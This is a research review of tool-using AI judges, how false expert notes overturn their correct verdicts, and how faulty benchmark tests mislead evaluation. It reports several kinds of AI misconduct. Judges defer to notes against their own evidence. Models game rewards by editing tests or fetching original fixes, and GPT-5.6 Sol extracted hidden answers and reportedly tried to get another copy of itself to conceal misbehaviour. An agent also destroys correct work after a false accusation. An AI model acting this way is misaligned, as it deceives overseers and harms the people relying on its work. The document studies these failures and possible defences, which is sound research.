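The four judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judged about 980 attempts at tasks from five datasets. Three are the file, database and deep search tasks from *AJ-Bench*. The other two are Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents carry out tasks on a command line, and SWE-bench Verified, where they fix reported bugs in real software. The judge received the agent's full trajectory and could run code, query databases and inspect files, or look up web pages for the search tasks. The ground truth comes from scripts and tests, except for the search tasks, where *AJ-Bench* relies on human annotators.

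Each judge assessed every attempt three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with one sentence added to the judge's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), telling it that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and determined "with confidence" either that it met all the requirements or that it did not. The researchers always used the version that contradicted the judge's earlier verdict, so the added sentence was false whenever the judge had been right.

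In one task, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. With no verdict given beforehand, the judge counted the new rows, checked their ID numbers and required fields, and passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. After reading a note that an expert had judged the work a failure, it ran much the same checks and found the same 200 rows. It wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, then added "I defer to the expert's judgment" and failed the work.

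The harmful flip rate is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong when the note is added, much like the bias sensitivity rate in JudgeBiasBench. Sonnet 4.6, for example, judged 82 database attempts and was right about 57 without a note. With the note, it got 15 of those 57 wrong, a rate of 26 per cent.

### How many correct verdicts the note overturned

The table shows the harmful flip rate for each judge and dataset, with averages calculated from the study's figures.

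| Judge | Databases (%) | Files (%) | Web search (%) | Terminal-Bench (%) | SWE-bench (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48 | 40 | 36 | 39 | 37 | 40 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77 | 57 | 14 | 33 | 12 | 39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48 | 29 | 6 | 14 | 36 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 10 | 27 | 18 | 3 | 17 |

The study's headline finding is that a note overturns up to 40 per cent of a judge's correct verdicts, which matches the average for Opus 4.7. The highest single result is 77 per cent, but it comes from only 47 attempts.

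A judge's accuracy without a note is a poor guide to how easily a false note changes its verdict. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the four judges without a note, at 76.3 per cent, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 74.7 per cent. If false notes accompanied all the attempts each judge had marked correctly, and no others, Opus's accuracy would fall to 47.0 per cent and Sonnet's only to 66.8 per cent.

The notes also corrected some initially wrong verdicts, which Brown and colleagues call helpful flips. With a contradicting note on every attempt, Sonnet had 81 helpful flips and 78 harmful ones, so its accuracy hardly changed. Opus had 150 helpful flips and 287 harmful ones, and its accuracy fell to 62.3 per cent.

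Brown and colleagues attribute every change to the note, but some verdicts would have changed anyway. If a judge gets an attempt right in 80 per cent of its runs, a second set of three runs would produce the wrong majority about 10 per cent of the time, even without a note. Verdicts on most attempts are probably more consistent than this, and random error can't explain rates of 40 per cent or more. It could explain Sonnet's 3 per cent on SWE-bench. A second set of runs without the note, like the repeated prompts that Lukassen and colleagues used, would show how much to subtract from these rates.

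### The effect of wording, source and direction

The researchers also tried a much weaker note, in which someone who had "only skimmed" the work thought the agent might not have finished. It flipped 11 per cent of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31 per cent for the expert's note. The rate ranged from 7 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 to 14 per cent for Qwen3-235B. Random error matters more here because it could account for a good part of the 11 per cent.

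To find out which features of the note matter, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a more sensitive task. The model read failed attempts and marked which of seven or nine error types each one contained. The note claimed that the attempt contained all of them. The score is the share of error types left unmarked without the note that the judge marked with it. If the judge marked two of seven types without the note and three more with it, the score would be three out of five, or 60 per cent.

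A plain statement that the errors were present scored 65 per cent, while a note that an expert had flagged them and that the judge should verify them scored 22 per cent. More confident wording also scored higher, with 62 per cent for "definitely" and 22 per cent for a version that only called the errors possible.

The note's claimed source made a large difference. The figure was 80 per cent for a note credited to a domain expert, 54 per cent for an automated checker, and 38 per cent for an earlier language-model judge. The last result matters for systems in which a cheap judge screens work before a more expensive one does. With no named source the figure was 62 per cent, higher than for the automated checker, so removing the source's name may not help.

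The note's position also mattered. The same wording scored 77 per cent in the system prompt, 66 per cent in a user message at the end, and 43 per cent as a turn added to the agent's trajectory. This may be partly because models are trained to follow system prompts.

These scores measure how much the judge changed its assessment, not whether the change was right. The attempts had all failed, so they contained errors, and the judge may have caught some that it missed on its first reading, especially when the note only asked it to check.

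In the main experiment, false notes of failure usually overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than false notes of success did. On database tasks, notes of failure overturned 61 per cent of correct passes, while notes of success overturned 34 per cent of correct failures. On search tasks, the rates were 53 and 14 per cent. This may be because an attempt fails if it misses a single requirement, so a judge looking for a reason to fail the work needs only one doubtful detail. To pass faulty work, the judge has to explain away a fault it has already found.

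The pattern was reversed on SWE-bench, where notes of failure flipped 21 per cent of verdicts and notes of success flipped 36 per cent. Brown and colleagues suggest that the passing tests in the trajectories made it harder for the judge to deny success. Some of the flips to "pass" may have been right, since the benchmark's hidden tests sometimes reject correct solutions.

### Over-trust, hallucination and under-investigation

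To explain the harmful flips, the researchers gave Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick the ground truth and the judge's runs with and without the note. Each model assigned every flip to one of three failure modes. The researchers used the majority's choice, with Opus breaking ties.

- **Over-trust.** The judge finds the evidence and reaches the right conclusion, then changes its verdict to match the note, as with the 200 database records.
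- **Hallucination.** The judge invents a fact or a requirement that supports the note. In one case, an agent had sorted nine files into folders by size. The judge confirmed that all nine were in the right place, but failed the work on the theory that the real check would look at a different folder.
- **Under-investigation.** The judge skips a check that would have exposed the note as false. In one case, an agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees and instead built its own tables with 12 rows. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and rated the work 25 per cent complete. With a note that the work met every requirement, it never queried the real tables and gave a rating of 95 per cent.

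Over-trust accounted for 67 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's harmful flips and 75 per cent of Opus's. The study labels the Opus model as both 4.6 and 4.7 in this analysis. The open-weight judges' failures were spread more evenly across the three modes.

"Over-trust" includes both open deference and cases in which the judge keeps the same facts but interprets a requirement more strictly. In one search task, an agent had to name five East Asian stringed instruments on display at the Metropolitan Museum of Art. It called one of them a huqin, but the museum lists that instrument as an erhu. With and without the note, the judge found that the erhu belongs to the huqin family, yet it accepted the answer in two of three runs without the note and rejected it in every run with it. An expert's opinion is a fair reason to reconsider a close call like this, but the case of the 200 database records was not close.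 The study doesn't report what share of the over-trust was of each kind.

The 67 and 75 per cent figures also combine pass-or-fail verdicts with ratings of qualities such as robustness, which have no independent ground truth. On task success alone, the three models classified 46 per cent of the four judges' harmful flips as over-trust and 33 per cent as hallucination.

Human annotators found more over-trust than the models did. Three people classified 97 flips on task success without seeing the models' answers, and their majority labels were 73 per cent over-trust, 18 per cent under-investigation and 9 per cent hallucination. The three-model panel matched these labels 74 per cent of the time, slightly less often than Opus alone, at 77 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 matched only 34 per cent, about what guessing among three options would achieve.

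Similar evidence comes from agents that do the work themselves. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) falsely blamed 14 models for faults after the models had completed or inherited correct work. The worst-affected model damaged that work in 60 per cent of runs, and stronger models often did so after finding the evidence that supported the work. One agent, blamed for a certificate error on a website, recognised that removing the certificate would cut off secure access and removed it anyway. These agents had more reason for doubt than Brown and colleagues' judges did, because they could not access the facts that would have refuted the accusation, but they could have left the work alone and asked for more information.

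### Whether more investigation makes it worse

Brown and colleagues report that the Claude judges flipped more often when they investigated more, and conclude that telling a judge to look harder won't solve the problem. The correlation between the number of turns a judge took and whether it flipped was 0.21 for Opus 4.7 and 0.23 for Sonnet 4.6. The open-weight judges flipped less often when they took more turns, with correlations of −0.27 for GPT-OSS-120B and −0.12 for Qwen3-235B.

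A correlation of about 0.2 is weak, since it means the number of turns accounts for only 4 or 5 per cent of the variation in whether the Claude judges flipped. The judges also chose how long to investigate, and they probably took more turns on harder attempts, where their first verdict was less secure. Whatever leads a judge to flip may also make it take more turns. In the database example, the judge found clear evidence of success and then ran more checks to try to reconcile it with the expert's claim, so the conflict that ended in a flip also prolonged the investigation.

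Differences between the datasets are a further complication, because a dataset that needs more checks may also have a higher flip rate for other reasons. A better test would have the judge assess the same attempts under different limits, as *AJ-Bench* did, though without misleading notes. The over-trust cases are better evidence for the researchers' conclusion, since a judge that already has the decisive fact gains little from another query.

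### When deferring would be reasonable

Suppose a judge is right about 75 per cent of attempts and an expert about 90 per cent, and their errors are independent. If j is the judge's accuracy and e the expert's, the probability that the judge is right when they disagree is

j(1 − e) / [j(1 − e) + (1 − j)e].

With these figures it is 25 per cent. A judge that knew nothing else about the attempt would do well to accept the expert's verdict. The judges in the experiment were 70 to 76 per cent accurate, so following a real expert would often have been sensible.

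But the judges usually had other evidence. A judge that has counted 200 correct rows and checked the required fields may have 99 per cent confidence in its verdict on that attempt, whatever its average accuracy. If j is 0.99, the formula gives a 92 per cent chance that the judge is right despite the expert's disagreement. The expert might know about a requirement that the judge has missed, but the note in the experiment includes no such requirement or other specific objection that the judge could check.

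The notes in this experiment were much less reliable than an expert's should be. Each one contradicted the judge's earlier verdict, so it was true only when that verdict was wrong, which was 24 to 30 per cent of the time. The judges had no way to determine this rate. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that whether a model should change its answer depends on the support available to it at the time, not on whether the new answer is correct. By that standard, the judges had enough support for some of their harmful flips on close cases and too little for some of their helpful ones.

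Brown and colleagues found that about a third of helpful flips came from better investigation. In one search task, an agent claimed that a film director's list of favourites included *Fanny and Alexander*, but the website blocked the page. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was true. With a note that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the list, saw that the film wasn't on it, and correctly failed the answer. Another 38 per cent of helpful flips came from reinterpreting the same evidence, and the remaining 29 per cent from deferring to a note that happened to be right.

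### What a warning gains and loses

The researchers tested four defences on Sonnet 4.6. The last column of the table estimates the net change in correct verdicts per 1,000 attempts if every attempt carries a contradicting note. The estimate assumes that the judge would get 747 of them right without a note, as Sonnet did in the main experiment.

| Defence | Harmful flips (%) | Helpful flips (%) | Net change per 1,000 |
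|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 30 | −59 |
| One-line warning | 5 | 12 | −7 |
| Evidence required for every criterion | 16 | 19 | −71 |
| Guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8 | 13 | −27 |
| Second check of "fail" verdicts | 16 | 29 | −46 |

The one-line warning, which says that any earlier review may be unreliable and that the judge should reach its own conclusion, worked best. It cut harmful flips from 18 to 5 per cent, but also cut helpful ones from 30 to 12 per cent. Requiring evidence for every criterion prevented few harmful flips and lost many helpful ones, so on these figures it is worse than no defence. The second check, a separate call without tools, overturns a "fail" verdict that cites no specific fault, so it can't catch faulty work that a false note led the judge to pass.

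The rates without a defence don't match the main experiment, in which Sonnet's overall rates were 11 per cent for harmful flips and 33 per cent for helpful ones. The study doesn't explain the difference, so the comparison between defences is more reliable than the exact size of any effect. The warning may also work less well against other misleading cues, because the researchers knew what kind of note it had to counter. The same is true of the longer guidance, which tells the judge not to count an expert's earlier review as evidence.

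Whether to use the warning depends on how reliable the notes are. Suppose they come from a reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time and whose errors are independent of the judge's. If the flip rates stayed the same, the notes would add about 55 correct verdicts per 1,000 attempts without the warning and 24 with it. The warning would help only if the reviewer was right less than about 68 per cent of the time.

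Shapira and colleagues found the same trade-off in newer models answering multiple-choice questions. When a user suggested a different answer, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 per cent of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27 and 98 per cent. Prompts that made models less likely to follow users also made them less likely to follow good sources. The Opus model was the harder of the two to sway in this test, whereas in Brown and colleagues' experiment it was the Sonnet model. The tasks are very different, but it isn't safe to assume that a judge's successor will behave the same way.

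The simplest protection is to leave the earlier verdict out of the prompt, as *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) recommends for irrelevant scores. Telling the judge to ignore such scores is less reliable; *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes earlier work in which that instruction didn't remove their effect.

If the earlier verdict might be useful, the judge could reach its own verdict first, then see the earlier one in a second call. The evaluator could then send disagreements to a person. Brown and colleagues didn't test this, but *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that a related method, which locks in the judge's evidence, generally made judges less likely to follow the labels they were given.

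Where a reliable measurement exists, a fixed rule can use it to decide the verdict. In a small preliminary study, Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent repeatedly revise a sign-up page. The agent claimed an improvement all 54 times, but 56 per cent of its changes either produced no gain in simulated sign-ups or reduced them. A strong judge read the page and the changes, yet 44 per cent of the changes it accepted had made things worse. A gate that accepted a change only when the measured sign-ups rose couldn't make this mistake. But the gate was a fixed rule with access to the true result, so its success doesn't show how a judge would behave if it could look up the same number.

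### Position bias and self-preference with tools

Brown and colleagues show that a tool-using judge can be biased, but they didn't give the same notes to the same judges without tools, so we can't tell whether tools reduce the bias. The nearest comparison is *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, in which judges saw arbitrary scores presented as earlier evaluations, and 10 per cent of initially correct verdicts changed to the wrong label that the researchers had assigned. That is well below the 31 per cent for the expert's note, but the tasks and cues differed too much to conclude that tools make judges more suggestible.

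No study seems to have measured position bias or self-preference in the same judge with and without tools. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) checks for both biases in judges that review coding agents' trajectories, but doesn't make this comparison. A direct test wouldn't be difficult. For position bias, an evaluator could run the order-swap test on the same judge with and without a code interpreter.

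Brown and colleagues' study contains only one hint of self-preference. Sonnet 4.6 produced all the Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench trajectories, and when it judged them, its harmful flip rates were 18 and 3 per cent, compared with 39 and 37 per cent for Opus 4.7. The researchers describe this as consistent with self-preference, but Sonnet also flipped less than Opus on the other three datasets, so it may just be harder to sway.

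Sonnet was much less likely to correct a wrong verdict when it was judging its own work. Contradicting notes corrected 60 to 75 per cent of its wrong verdicts on the *AJ-Bench* tasks. On its own work, they corrected 8 of 107 on SWE-bench and none of 37 on Terminal-Bench, where Opus corrected 18 of 41. This would look like self-preference if most of Sonnet's errors were passes for failed work, but the study doesn't report how many were. Sonnet may instead have repeated a misunderstanding that it had when it did the work. Giving the same judges a set of attempts by several models, including Sonnet, would help to separate these explanations.

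## When the tool or test gives the wrong answer

A tool-using judge can fail because it chooses the wrong tool, ignores correct evidence, or gets a wrong answer from the tool. Suppose a test for a sorting function mistakenly lists [1, 3] as the correct result for [3, 1, 3]. A judge that relies on this test will pass a function that drops duplicates and fail a correct one.

Such errors are easiest to count in coding benchmarks, because several teams have rechecked the tests. Similar tests also provide rewards for training coding models and ground truth for studies of judges. Brown and colleagues, for instance, used SWE-bench Verified, so a judge in their study could be marked wrong for accepting a working fix that the tests rejected.

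### How a test rejects correct code

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Each pairs a reported issue with the pull request (a proposed set of code changes) that resolved it. The model sees the issue and the code from before the pull request, and writes its own fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, including those from the pull request. Developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, not every fix that would work.

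One of the issues concerns Pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of code and was ignoring type hints. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, although the issue never mentions it. If a model solves the problem without a function of that name, the tests stop with an import error before they check its fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent, the tests were too narrow, like the one for Pyreverse. In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide, because they checked for things the description didn't ask for. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical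 function, but the tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to the problems OpenAI chose to audit, which were ones a capable model often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500. o3 consistently solved the other 362, so their tests must accept at least some solutions, but they may also accept wrong ones, which the audit didn't look for.

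OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. In July 2026 it withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. In one, the instructions show a line of text that starts with one space, but the hidden tests require two.

The best score on those tasks had reached 80.3 per cent. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70 per cent, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. On others, a model may have guessed the hidden requirement, remembered the original fix from its training data or found it during the task. OpenAI saw signs of models remembering fixes in its February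 audit, when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes. A faulty test can therefore favour a model that remembers the original fix over one that solves the problem independently.

### Why strong models lose the most

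Suppose a test suite rejects 20 per cent of correct solutions and accepts 5 per cent of wrong ones. The table shows how these errors affect three models of different accuracy.

| Solutions that are correct (%) | Solutions that pass (%) | Rejected solutions that are correct (%) | Accepted solutions that are wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5 | 2 | 36 |
| 50 | 42.5 | 17 | 6 |
| 90 | 72.5 | 65 | 1 |

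The suite rejects 100 of the middle model's 500 correct solutions and 475 of its 500 wrong ones, so 17 per cent of the rejections are mistakes. It rejects 180 of the strongest model's 900 correct solutions and 95 of its 100 wrong ones, so 65 per cent of those rejections are mistakes. The suite's errors lower the strongest model's score by 17.5 points and the middle model's by 7.5, and even a perfect model would score only 80.

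For the weakest model, the main problem is false acceptance. More than a third of its accepted solutions are wrong, which matters if a developer is training a model on tasks it can rarely solve. An evaluator with limited time should therefore start with the failures when reviewing a strong model and with the successes when reviewing a weak one.

The errors are concentrated in particular tasks. The test for `get_annotation` rejects nearly every correct fix that uses another name, so repeated attempts can't average the error out. A task that no model solves may therefore look very hard when it is only broken. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team that develops the Qwen models, reports that unclear instructions or mismatched tests were much more common among tasks the team's model never solved than among tasks it often solved.

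### How a test accepts wrong code

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task is to make Django pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables have to be text, so the original fix converts the password to text first. The benchmark's test uses only the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five fixes that leave out the conversion pass the test but fail when the password is a number.

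Yu and colleagues wrote stronger tests for half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 fixes from the 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 (about 20 per cent). The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, and it dropped to fifth place. If the new tests are right, the original tests accepted 83 of that agent's wrong fixes and rejected at most 106 others. That is a false acceptance rate of at least 44 per cent, far above the 5 per cent in the worked example.

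Some of the new tests may themselves be too wide. The Django issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, so a reviewer applying OpenAI's criteria might object to a test that requires them to work. An earlier project, *UTBoost* (2025), found only 169 wrongly accepted fixes from the agents of that time on the same benchmark. The number found depends on how hard researchers look for faults and how much they think an issue implies.

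OpenAI's February audit suggests that scores on SWE-bench Verified are too low, while Yu and colleagues' results suggest that they are too high. Tests can err in one direction on some problems and in the other direction on others, so the errors may partly cancel in the total score. They don't cancel for a judge evaluating a single fix, or for a model that learns from each verdict.

### Answers built to pass the test

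The errors so far arise without anyone trying to exploit them, but when a model's reward depends on a test, training can teach the model to pass the test without doing the task. For example, it might look up the original fix online or edit the tests. *The Verification Horizon* treats this "reward hacking" as a special case of false acceptance.

The Qwen team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and switched off network access for tasks that didn't need it. These measures seem to have helped, since runs in which the model tampered with tests or searched the project's history passed less often than average. But in 4.3 per cent of runs the model looked for finished solutions elsewhere, and 72 per cent of those runs passed, compared with 60 per cent of all runs.

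The team then added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory, including commands, network access and opened files. The monitor checks the trajectory against a list of suspicious patterns, such as a search for the original pull request, and lowers the reward when it finds a match. Periodically during training, an AI agent reviews a sample of runs for new tricks, and the team adds recurring ones to the list. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench, and its last row is calculated from the other two.

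| Share of runs | Trained without the monitor (%) | Trained with the monitor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut detected | 40.2 | 60.5 |
| Passed the tests, shortcut detected | 28.6 | 0.6 |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8 | 61.1 |

Training with the monitor made the model's test results worse. The improvement appears only when the evaluator also considers how each run passed. However, the same monitor helped train the model and measure the result, so the 0.6 per cent includes only shortcuts that the monitor could detect, and the model may have learned others.

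The Qwen team found another kind of exploitation in web design tasks. When the reward came from a judge that read the code and looked at screenshots, the model learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its scores. When the judge operated the page in a browser, the score depended more on what the page did, and code length stayed stable. This is some evidence that a tool can weaken a length bias as well as supply missing facts.

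The team's experiments show that closing the known loopholes wasn't enough, even with the company's own models and tasks. The team concludes that no fixed reward can keep working as models improve, but the experiments don't establish anything that general.

### How to score a run that cheats

Evaluators who detect cheating still have to decide what to do with the affected runs. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced models, faced this problem when estimating the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long people need, that the model completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put code in its trial submissions to reveal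 the hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest estimate about level with Claude Opus 4.6. The 270-hour estimate is nearly seven working weeks. Counting the cheating runs as failures is fair if the question is whether the model did the task as set, but it may understate what the model can do, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

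METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The figures also depend on how well METR detected cheating, because a run with undetected cheating counts as a success under every rule.

### Evidence from the web

Running a test shows what a program did, but a judge that searches the web finds only what someone wrote and has to assess whether it is true. Suppose an answer recommends a dose of a drug, and the judge finds a page giving the same dose. The page may be out of date, or the dose may be for children. A second page that agrees adds little if both copied the same source. If the judge opens only the links the answer cites, it can check whether the answer matches its sources, but not whether the sources are right.

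A judge can misinterpret even a reliable page. In *AJ-Bench*, most of DeepSeek-V3.2's deep search mistakes were errors of interpretation. A page on the right subject can seem to confirm a claim that it doesn't support. These errors are harder to count than faulty tests because pages change and each judge may find different ones.

### Repairing the tests

Defenders of executable checks can reply that a faulty test can be corrected more directly than a judge model's bias toward a certain style of code. An engineer can run the test, find the line that rejects a good fix and correct it, which makes later verdicts more accurate.

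Yu and colleagues automated much of this work. Language models wrote tests for parts of the code that the original tests didn't reach, and loosened any that required details of the original fix. They then wrote altered versions of that fix. The system added a test to reject each wrong version that passed, and relaxed any test that rejected an equivalent version. But three language models voted on which versions were equivalent, so the repaired tests still depend partly on models' judgment.

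Audits also miss faults. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. The later audit still found faults in at least 82 of those 500. Tests are even harder to repair when a judge writes new ones for each answer, as in Findeis and colleagues' system, because there is no fixed suite to correct. The evaluator would have to save the tests and check a sample.

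### What a judge can catch

Tool-using judges can help find faulty tests. For the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI used an automated filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks, then had agents inspect the code, run the tests and study failed attempts. A researcher then reviewed the agents' findings, and the process marked 200 tasks as broken. Engineers who reviewed the same 286 tasks marked 249. The largest disagreement was over tests that check too little, which the engineers found in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1 per cent. The agents may have found fewer of these because a test that wrongly accepts a fix produces no error message to investigate, unlike one that wrongly rejects a fix.

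The Qwen team's judge of task quality had a similar weakness. Its best F1 against human labels was about 95 for judging whether the instructions were clear, but 81 for judging whether the tests matched the instructions, even when it could see the original fix.

A judge that reads a trajectory is best placed to catch misconduct that leaves a record, such as downloading a finished solution or editing a test. The missing conversion in the Django example is much harder to catch because the record may contain nothing suspicious. If AI agents overlooked the problem in 25 fixes, a judge built on a similar model may overlook it too.

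Reading the fix can reveal some faults that tests miss. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that 36.4 per cent of the clearly incorrect fixes that had passed the tests were wrong because of faulty extra changes, so a judge could look closely at any change the issue didn't require. It could also assess documentation and the fix's own tests, which hidden tests don't usually measure but METR's *Research Update* (2025) includes in its manual reviews.

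Some developers replace the tests with a model that scores an agent's work without running anything. That avoids faulty tests but introduces the model's own errors. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reports that these learned critics can be sensitive to changes in the agent's model or in the software around it. Using such a judge alongside the tests, and sending disagreements to a person, seems safer than relying on either alone.

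Even then, the judge can use only what is in the trajectory. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see, but warned that a later model seen misbehaving less often might only have learned to avoid detection.
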